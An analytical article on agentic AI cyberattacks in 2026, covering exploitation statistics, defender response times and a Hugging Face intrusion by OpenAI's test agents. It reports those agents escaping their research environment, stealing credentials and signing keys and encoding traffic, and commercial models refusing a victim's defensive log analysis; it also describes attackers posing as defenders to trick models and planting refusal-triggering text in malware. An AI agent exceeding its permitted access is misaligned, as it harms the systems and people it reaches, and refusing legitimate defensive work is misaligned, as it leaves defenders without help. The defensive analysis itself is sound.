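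The Infosecurity Magazine opinion article *Agentic AI will Supercharge Cyber Threats* argues that agents make attacks faster and more persistent but leave the fundamentals of cybercrime unchanged. If that is right, the use of familiar methods in an attack is not evidence that no agent was involved. The agents in the documented cases relied on old passwords, published exploits and standard tools.

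Most of the people who report on agentic attacks work for companies that sell protection against them, including Google, CrowdStrike, NorForge and Palo Alto Networks. Joyce used the April interview to describe Google's new security products as well as the threat. This commercial interest is a good reason to distrust phrases such as "machine speed" when no measurement comes with them, but a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks happened, because several companies found Cairn in criminal use. However, outsiders cannot yet check NorForge's count, because the company has kept the panels' addresses secret to protect the victims.

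Sceptics can have commercial interests too. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are exploiting, and that information is worth more if only a few of the many new flaws matter. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) concludes that AI-assisted discovery of flaws has been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". Of 1,061 flaws whose discovery researchers had credited to AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws.

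VulnCheck tested whether attackers favour the flaws that AI finds, many of which researchers had reported so that vendors could fix them. The result is limited evidence about AI attacks in general, although it is sometimes taken that way, because an agent can also use flaws that people discovered years ago. The Next Web compares the result with earlier warnings that attackers with advanced models would exploit a flood of new flaws, and concludes, "It has not happened." But the data end in June, before the Hugging Face break-in and before anyone had reported the Cairn attacks.

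### Agents that investigators do not recognise

The known cases may also be a small part of the total. A company under attack can see the requests sent to its servers and any commands the attacker runs there, but not who or what chose them. Pasquini and colleagues call the defender's position "blind". In the DeepSeek case, Unit 42 could identify the model because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files.

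In almost every major case, the best evidence came from the computers that ran the agents, which investigators usually can't access. Anthropic had the transcripts of the 2025 espionage campaign because the spies used its model. The agents in the six-hour credential theft ran in a victim's cloud. OpenAI had the records of its own test agents, and exploit_agent and Cairn were found on exposed servers.

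A careful attacker who ran an open-weight model on private machines would leave no such evidence. Snorre saw no sign of state-sponsored groups on the open Cairn panels, but assumes that such groups know how to secure a control panel, so their absence from the sample shows little about whether they use Cairn.

Documented cases could severely understate the number of agentic attacks. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 of 20,000 intrusions in a year, or 5%, but investigators recognise an agent only when its operator makes a revealing mistake, which happens in one case in 50. They would document 20 agentic attacks, or 0.1% of all intrusions.

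The number of documented cases can also rise even if attackers do nothing differently. If investigators learned where to look and began to recognise one case in ten, the 20 cases would become 100. Something like this probably happened in the autumn, since NorForge started looking for Cairn panels only after Gambit Security's discovery. New panels kept appearing during the search, so the activity was continuing, but nobody knows how much went unnoticed earlier in the year.

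Pasquini and colleagues have developed a way to learn more about attackers from the victim's side. They build decoy services that seem to offer something valuable, such as access keys, and that require the visitor to complete certain steps to get it. One decoy requires the visitor to name its AI model and explain each request in writing. It also delays its reply to one request to measure when the visitor's software times out. The responses can offer clues about the model and its harness, the software that runs it, because models differ in how they write and harnesses differ in how they handle delays and secrets.

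In tests with 15 models, the decoys identified the right model about 90% of the time. In 92% of runs, they also identified which of four harnesses the agent used. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still helped identify the model.

The method assumes that the attacker is an agent, and the researchers measured how well the method tells one agent from another. To estimate how many visitors are agents, they would need to test it on human attackers too. Some agents may also avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacking agent recognised 97% of publicly available decoys when told what to look for, and 19% when not.

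### What the count of zero-days can show

Because there is so little direct evidence, people look for signs of agents in other statistics, such as the number of zero-days that attackers exploit. That number averaged eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month from January to August 2026, and reached 22 in August.

The figures for 2026 come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, and the August number comes from Mascellino (2026), *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. The monthly average of 11 zero-days includes August's 22, so it is higher than the average for the earlier months. Eight months at 11 gives 88 zero-days, which leaves about 66 for the seven months other than August.

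SecurityWeek's *Google: Half of 2025's 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises* provides Google's totals for earlier years.

| Period | Exploited zero-days | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 78 | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 90 | 7.5 |
| January–July 2026 | About 66 | About 9.4 |
| August 2026 | 22 | 22 |

Nearly all of the apparent surge happened in a single month. Until July, the rate was only about one per month higher than in 2023, when few people worried about AI agents carrying out attacks.

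August was probably not just an unlucky month. If zero-days occurred independently at the January–July rate, a month with 22 or more would happen about once in 3,000 months. But they do not occur independently, because an attacker may need two flaws to break into one product, and a single investigation can uncover several. Attackers exploited such a pair in PaperCut in late August. One month of data is too little to tell whether August was a cluster of related flaws or the start of a lasting change.

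There are several ways for the number to rise without any agent attacking anyone:

- Ordinary groups may have become more active. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Google linked at least ten of the zero-days in 2025 to Chinese espionage groups, twice as many as in 2024. Companies that sell spyware were another leading source. The Lazarus campaign that researchers described in August also used a Windows zero-day.
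- People may have used AI to find flaws and then carried out the attacks themselves. A criminal probably had such help with the zero-day exploit that Google discovered in May. This would support the claim that attackers use AI, but not the other two.
- Vendors may have fallen behind. Google counts a flaw as a zero-day if somebody exploits it before a patch is publicly available, even if the vendor already knows about it. In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws, and Oracle fixed 1,449, compared with 309 a year earlier. If a longer queue delays some patches, more attacks will come before the fix.
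- Defenders may have become better at noticing attacks, partly because they use AI themselves.

Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each of these contributed to the August zero-days. Even in 2025, Google could attribute fewer than half of the year's zero-days to any attacker.

Google emphasized n-days rather than zero-days. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the increase in zero-days as marginal, and *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) quotes the company's statement that there was no "flood of new zero-days".

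Its totals support this. Attackers exploited 127 flaws in 2025, or 10.6 a month, and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or 17.6 a month. Subtracting the monthly average of zero-days leaves about 2.6 n-days a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026. The monthly rate of n-days rose to about two and a half times its 2025 level, while the rate of zero-days rose by little more than a third, even with August included.

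One would expect this if attackers were using AI to turn patches into exploits, which Google considers possible but has not shown. The statistic would be the same whether a person pasted patches into a chatbot or used a system like exploit_agent.

Defenders' use of AI can similarly lead to more attacks, even when the AI carries out none of them. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) describes a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI agent found for defensive purposes. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its public announcement, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

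More known flaws do not necessarily mean more attacks. New disclosures doubled between January and August, to 10,740 a month, but attackers had exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

Other companies' counts of exploited flaws do not show a surge. Cyber Daily reports the one from the security company Rapid7.

| Source | Flaws exploited | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google, January–August 2026 | 141 | Up from 127 in the whole of 2025 |
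| VulnCheck, January–June 2026 | 495 | Up 10% on the previous six months |
| Rapid7 | 40 | Slightly down on a year earlier |

The totals differ so much because the companies count different things. VulnCheck, for example, includes old flaws when it first learns they have been exploited, and a third of its total were flaws in software for managing websites. It also found that the share of flaws exploited on or before the day they were published had fallen from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4%. This doesn't support the idea that zero-days were increasing in the first half of the year, though they could still have increased in August.

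All of these statistics count flaws, so they are a poor measure of how common agents are. A flaw adds one to the total whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand. An agent that logs in with a leaked password, as the one at Tarn Freight did, adds nothing to the total. Flaws in a company's own online service are often not listed in the public catalogue, so the ones that OpenAI's agents found at Hugging Face may be missing too. The total could also double without any agents being involved.

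## Whether defenders can keep pace

Security companies often claim that agents are too fast for human defenders. Rapid7 even calls manual detection obsolete, because agents don't pause between stages as human attackers do.

One way to test the claim is to treat an intrusion as a race. The attacker wins if:

time to reach the objective < time to detect + time to assess + time to contain

Detection starts when the attacker gets in and ends with an alert. Assessment ends when somebody knows the attack is real and roughly how far it has spread, and containment ends when the attacker has lost access.

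### A six-hour attack on a Saturday

Suppose an agent enters Tarn Freight's network at 14:00 on a Saturday and needs six hours to steal the contracts. Security software raises an alert after one hour. A responder needs an hour to assess the alert and another to cut the agent off. Either nobody reads the alert until the office opens on Monday, or the software pages a responder, who starts work ten minutes later.

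| Event | Alert waits for Monday | Alert pages a responder |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gets in | Saturday 14:00 | Saturday 14:00 |
| Software raises an alert | Saturday 15:00 | Saturday 15:00 |
| Responder starts assessing | Monday 09:00 | Saturday 15:10 |
| Responder starts containing | Monday 10:00 | Saturday 16:10 |
| Agent loses access | Monday 11:00 | Saturday 17:10 |
| Result | 39 hours too late | 2 hours 50 minutes to spare |

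The responder works equally fast in both versions. In the first, the alert goes unread for 42 of the 45 hours between entry and containment.

An agent that finished its attack in three hours would succeed even with somebody on call, because the paged responder cuts off access three hours and ten minutes after entry. AI can shorten the assessment. Elastic, which sells tools for this, advertises that its own security team cut the time it spends sorting an alert from 30 minutes to under three. If Tarn Freight's assessment also became ten times faster, it would contain the agent after two hours and 16 minutes. An attack that takes minutes would still succeed unless software cut off the agent without waiting for a person.

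### How fast each side is

Attackers were already fast before agents were common. CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminals' average breakout time, the time from first access to lateral movement, was 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies that the 2024 average was roughly 48 minutes.

Detection usually takes much longer. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, found that intruders were in a network for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed.

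The best recent figures on patching come from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch flaws that the American government lists as known to be exploited, and CPO Magazine reports that they patched only 26% of them. According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, the median organisation had 16 such flaws to patch, up from 11 a year earlier.

| Measure | Latest figure | Previous figure | Period and sample |
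|---|---|---|---|
| Average breakout time | 29 minutes | About 48 minutes | Criminal intrusions seen by CrowdStrike, 2025 |
| Median time to detection | 14 days | 11 days | Mandiant's investigations, 2025 |
| Median time to detection, espionage and North Korean IT workers | 122 days | Not given | Mandiant's investigations, 2025 |
| Median time to patch | 43 days | 32 days | Known exploited flaws, November 2024 to October 2025 |

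Subtracting one of these figures from another would be misleading because they cover different victims, and an attacker who reaches a second machine hasn't necessarily reached the objective. Mandiant attributes the slower detection mainly to long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers. Those intruders succeed by staying hidden, so defenders who reacted faster to alerts would not necessarily have caught them.

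Some of the acceleration also has nothing to do with AI. Criminal groups that specialise in breaking in often pass their access to another group. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations. Mandiant attributes the drop in time to the groups now working together directly, instead of the first group looking for a buyer on an underground market.

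The patching figures complicate the claim that faster exploits are a disaster for defenders. If half of all vulnerable machines remain exposed after 43 days, and their owners patch at a steady rate, 98% are still exposed after one day and 80% after two weeks. An attacker who needed one day to build an exploit would have about a quarter more targets than one who needed two weeks. In the earlier example of websites that patched much faster, the same improvement nearly quadrupled the number of targets. Faster exploits therefore help attackers most against organisations that patch quickly, because those that patch slowly were already exposed to slower attackers.

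All these figures predate the agentic attacks of 2026. They show that many defenders were losing the race to people.

### Hugging Face's response

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents is the best evidence of how a capable security team copes with an agentic attack. Hugging Face already used language models to sort its security alerts, and the models linked several signals that together revealed the intrusion.

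But the system did not treat the result as urgent. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, explains that it failed to raise the alert's severity and page the on-call team, which delayed the response. noze, using the same timeline, instead blames a failure to connect the signals. Hatagale's explanation is more likely, because Hugging Face says that connecting the signals exposed the attack, and Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* also describes a failure to alert the team.

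According to Breached.company, the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access. About 46 hours passed between the two, close to the 45 in the Tarn Freight example.

Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents took four hours and 53 minutes to get from a first foothold to full control of machines in a cluster. That is a short time, but a responder paged in the first hour would still have had nearly four hours before the agents controlled a machine. An SC Media opinion article discusses why human-speed defence has failed, but in this case the people on call were not alerted in time to respond.

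An alert helps only if the person who receives it understands it. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the break-in, traced it to the agents and advised that the test could continue. At Hugging Face, each of the agents' early probes looked too minor to escalate, according to SANS, a security training organisation whose former chief of research co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident.

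Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 20 July that the company believed it had caught the attack before the humans behind it became involved, which made it easier to defeat, but there were no humans behind it. The agents had also copied the private data they wanted before Hugging Face cut off their access, so strictly speaking the company responded too late, though the data proved useless to the agents.

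The investigation went better. Hugging Face ran AI analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Nobody repeated the work by hand to check, but the estimate is plausible given the number of events.

The AI also found stolen secrets that a simple search missed. Because the agents had encoded much of their traffic, an ordinary scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets the team eventually identified. A company that replaced only that quarter would have left the attackers with working credentials.

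Even good analysis could not always distinguish malicious files from harmless ones. SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because scattered pieces of benchmark code looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rebuilding is expensive, but it means responders don't have to prove that each suspicious file is harmless.

### When the defender's model refuses

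Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The logs contained real exploits and attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its control.

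Critics of the safeguards took the episode as proof that such restrictions do harm. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, as saying that the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security". Sacks saw no reason to forbid American models from doing work that Chinese models do without difficulty. Delangue argued that a team responding to an incident can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but it is complaining about something that actually happened to it.

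There is also a good argument for the refusals. Soni and Singh point out that defensive work is often hard to distinguish from hacking, and that attackers have tricked models by posing as defenders. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign also misrepresented their purpose to Claude. Anthropic had another reason to be strict, because in June 2026 the Trump administration had used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a way around Fable's cyber safeguards.

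Hugging Face took a more moderate position than many who cited it. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and recommended that defenders have a suitable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident.

The blogger dyb argues that the dispute distracts from the causes of the breach. The agents got in through a system that processed untrusted data and spread because credentials were badly arranged. The refusals came later, during the clean-up. This account of the causes is right, but defenders also have to keep pace during clean-up, because they cannot be sure that an attacker has lost access until they know which credentials the attacker holds.

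A filter that checks only the request cannot distinguish someone investigating an exploit from someone using one. Knowing who the customer is helps more. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* describes programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI that relax refusals for approved defenders, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the attack. A company that waits for an incident before applying may be approved too late. Approved accounts would also be attractive to thieves.

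According to WWT, some attackers now put material in their malware that is meant to make a defender's model refuse to analyse it. This gives defenders a reason to keep a second model available, even if the first rarely refuses.

Attackers can also download GLM-5.2, so when a commercial model refuses to help them, they lose only its lead over the best open-weight model, which AISI estimated at four to seven months. That lead may be worth protecting, since the newest models find flaws that older ones miss. The same restrictions are much less useful when applied to a known company that is trying to read its own logs.

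### Defences that do not depend on reaction speed

Some defences work even if nobody sees an alert. The simplest is to limit what each account can do, and the July attack happened to test this. Hatagale reports that permission rules blocked every real attempt to change Hugging Face's cloud resources. OpenAI describes an agent that obtained one machine's temporary credentials. The agent could read information about that machine but could not list the rest of the cluster or its secrets.

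Speed made the failure worse where the limits were missing. One stored secret contained 136 keys and included a credential that Hugging Face had mistakenly given administrator rights across clusters. The agents took control of two clusters within one second, too fast for any responder to intervene. If each cluster had had its own limited credential, the agents would have had to steal a second one, giving defenders another chance to notice.

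Separated networks slow an attacker in the same way, but only if an attacker inside one network cannot find credentials there for entering another. One rule stopped Hugging Face's dataset software from contacting an internal address that the agents were trying to reach. The agents then got the software to read local files, which the rule did not cover. They got past other network restrictions by stealing a key to the company's private network.

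Short-lived credentials limit how long a theft remains useful. A password that expires after an hour is worthless to an attacker who returns the next day, even if nobody noticed the theft. At Hugging Face, however, the agents also stole a key that the company used to sign identity tokens, so they could issue themselves new valid tokens at any time. Hatagale recommends keeping such keys in a system that can sign tokens without revealing the key.

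Any of these controls can fail, so OpenAI now advises using several that do not depend on one another. If three independent controls each stop 90% of attempts, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. A person who tries ten routes then has about a 1% chance of getting through at least once, while an agent that tries a thousand has a 63% chance. A fourth control of the same quality reduces the agent's chance to about 10%. These figures are rough because real attempts aren't independent and many fail for the same reason, but an agent's persistence clearly makes each missing layer more dangerous.

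Decoys, such as fake credentials and servers, waste an attacker's time, but they mainly provide a warning, so their value depends partly on how quickly someone acts on it. The warning is unusually trustworthy because no legitimate user has a reason to touch a decoy, so it takes less time to assess.

SANS recommends decoys because agents cannot easily tell them from real systems. Tests partly support this. Agents on Liu and colleagues' practice networks kept connecting to decoys, but in an experiment cited by Pasquini and colleagues, an agent recognised nearly all public decoys once it was told what to look for. Attackers can easily add such a hint to an agent's instructions, so standard, publicly available decoys may not fool agents for long.

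### Letting software cut off access

Only an automatic response can act in time against an attacker who moves to a second machine in 27 seconds, but it will sometimes be wrong.

Suppose a company's software examines 10,000 suspicious events a month, two of which belong to real intrusions. If it flags both and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces about 100 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms are genuine even though it classifies 99% of events correctly.

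Whether a security system should act on its alarms automatically depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If 2% of alarms are real and cutting off a real intruder saves $1 million, acting on every alarm saves an average of about $20,000 per alarm. If disconnecting an innocent employee's laptop costs $5,000 in lost work, false alarms cost an average of about $4,900 per alarm, so the automatic response is worthwhile. If the machine processes customers' payments and an unnecessary shutdown costs $50,000, that average rises to about $49,000, and the company should ask a person first. An attacker who learns the rule could also trigger a shutdown deliberately.

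False alarms are a particular problem where normal work looks suspicious, as on Hugging Face's dataset servers, which exist to process files from strangers. Elastic lists behaviour that suggests an agent, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded or following a skilful move with a malformed command. It advises using these signs to help interpret other alerts, not as standalone rules for blocking activity.

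Containment can be disruptive even when the alarm is real. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 software repositories that its agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. It then stopped ExploitGym from running and at first blocked outbound network access for every program in that research environment. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter controls slowed its research. Those measures were justified, but a company that took them after a false alarm would do itself much of the damage that an attack would.

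Automatic action makes most sense where it is narrow and easy to reverse, such as ending one login session or isolating one machine for a few minutes while a person investigates. A decoy is a good trigger for it because decoys produce few false alarms.

Hatagale suggests a test using the public record of the Hugging Face attack. A company can replay the actions against its own defences in a safe environment and note which one first sets off an alarm. It should also check whether the rule that triggered the alarm fires during routine work. Counting actions instead of hours is sensible because an agent with more computing power could carry out the same sequence faster.

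### Whether AI favours attack or defence

The main argument that AI favours attackers is that it lets them fail many times with little effort. The agents at Hugging Face took about 17,600 recorded actions, most of which achieved nothing, and only 56 involved carrying data out. In the extract quoted by skybrian, Hugging Face describes the individual weaknesses as familiar ones that a capable person could have exploited. The agents succeeded by trying so many routes that they found a combination that worked. In Hugging Face's words, "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

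This argument holds only if there are ordinary weaknesses to find and nobody reacts to the failed attempts. If defenders block an attacker after its first hundred failures, it gains little from being willing to make another 17,000 attempts.

Defenders have an advantage because they can test their own systems first. They have the source code, they don't need to hide, and once they find a flaw they can stop and fix it. AISI, for example, ran an inexpensive test of its own research platform. OpenAI recommends that companies continuously use agents to try to break their own defences, since an accidental change can reopen a gap closed months before.

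This argument depends on defenders using their chance to look first, as OpenAI's experience shows. In early July, the company blocked the flaw that its agents had used to take over an internal software service, but within days they escaped through a different one that nobody knew about. After the incident, OpenAI used its models to search its critical systems for weaknesses, and they found further flaws in that software. OpenAI had access to the same models in June and might have found the flaw first if it had used them to check the service then.

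Defenders also need access to a model that is good enough and won't refuse their requests. Large companies can join the approved programmes or, like Hugging Face, run a powerful open-weight model themselves. A small business may have neither the hardware nor anyone to interpret the results, so it depends on its software suppliers and security company to do this work.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the fix is installed. TokenFeed describes software security as a race through four stages: detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating the repair and spreading the patch. AI has greatly sped up detection, and can help verify flaws and write repairs. Spreading the patch often depends on thousands of organisations installing it, which took them a median of 43 days even for flaws already under attack.

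The balance therefore differs between kinds of software. A company that runs an online service can find a flaw, fix it and protect every user the same day, without showing attackers where the flaw was. The maker of a program that runs on customers' own machines has to publish the fix and wait for customers to install it, and a system like exploit_agent can start analyzing the fix as soon as it is published.
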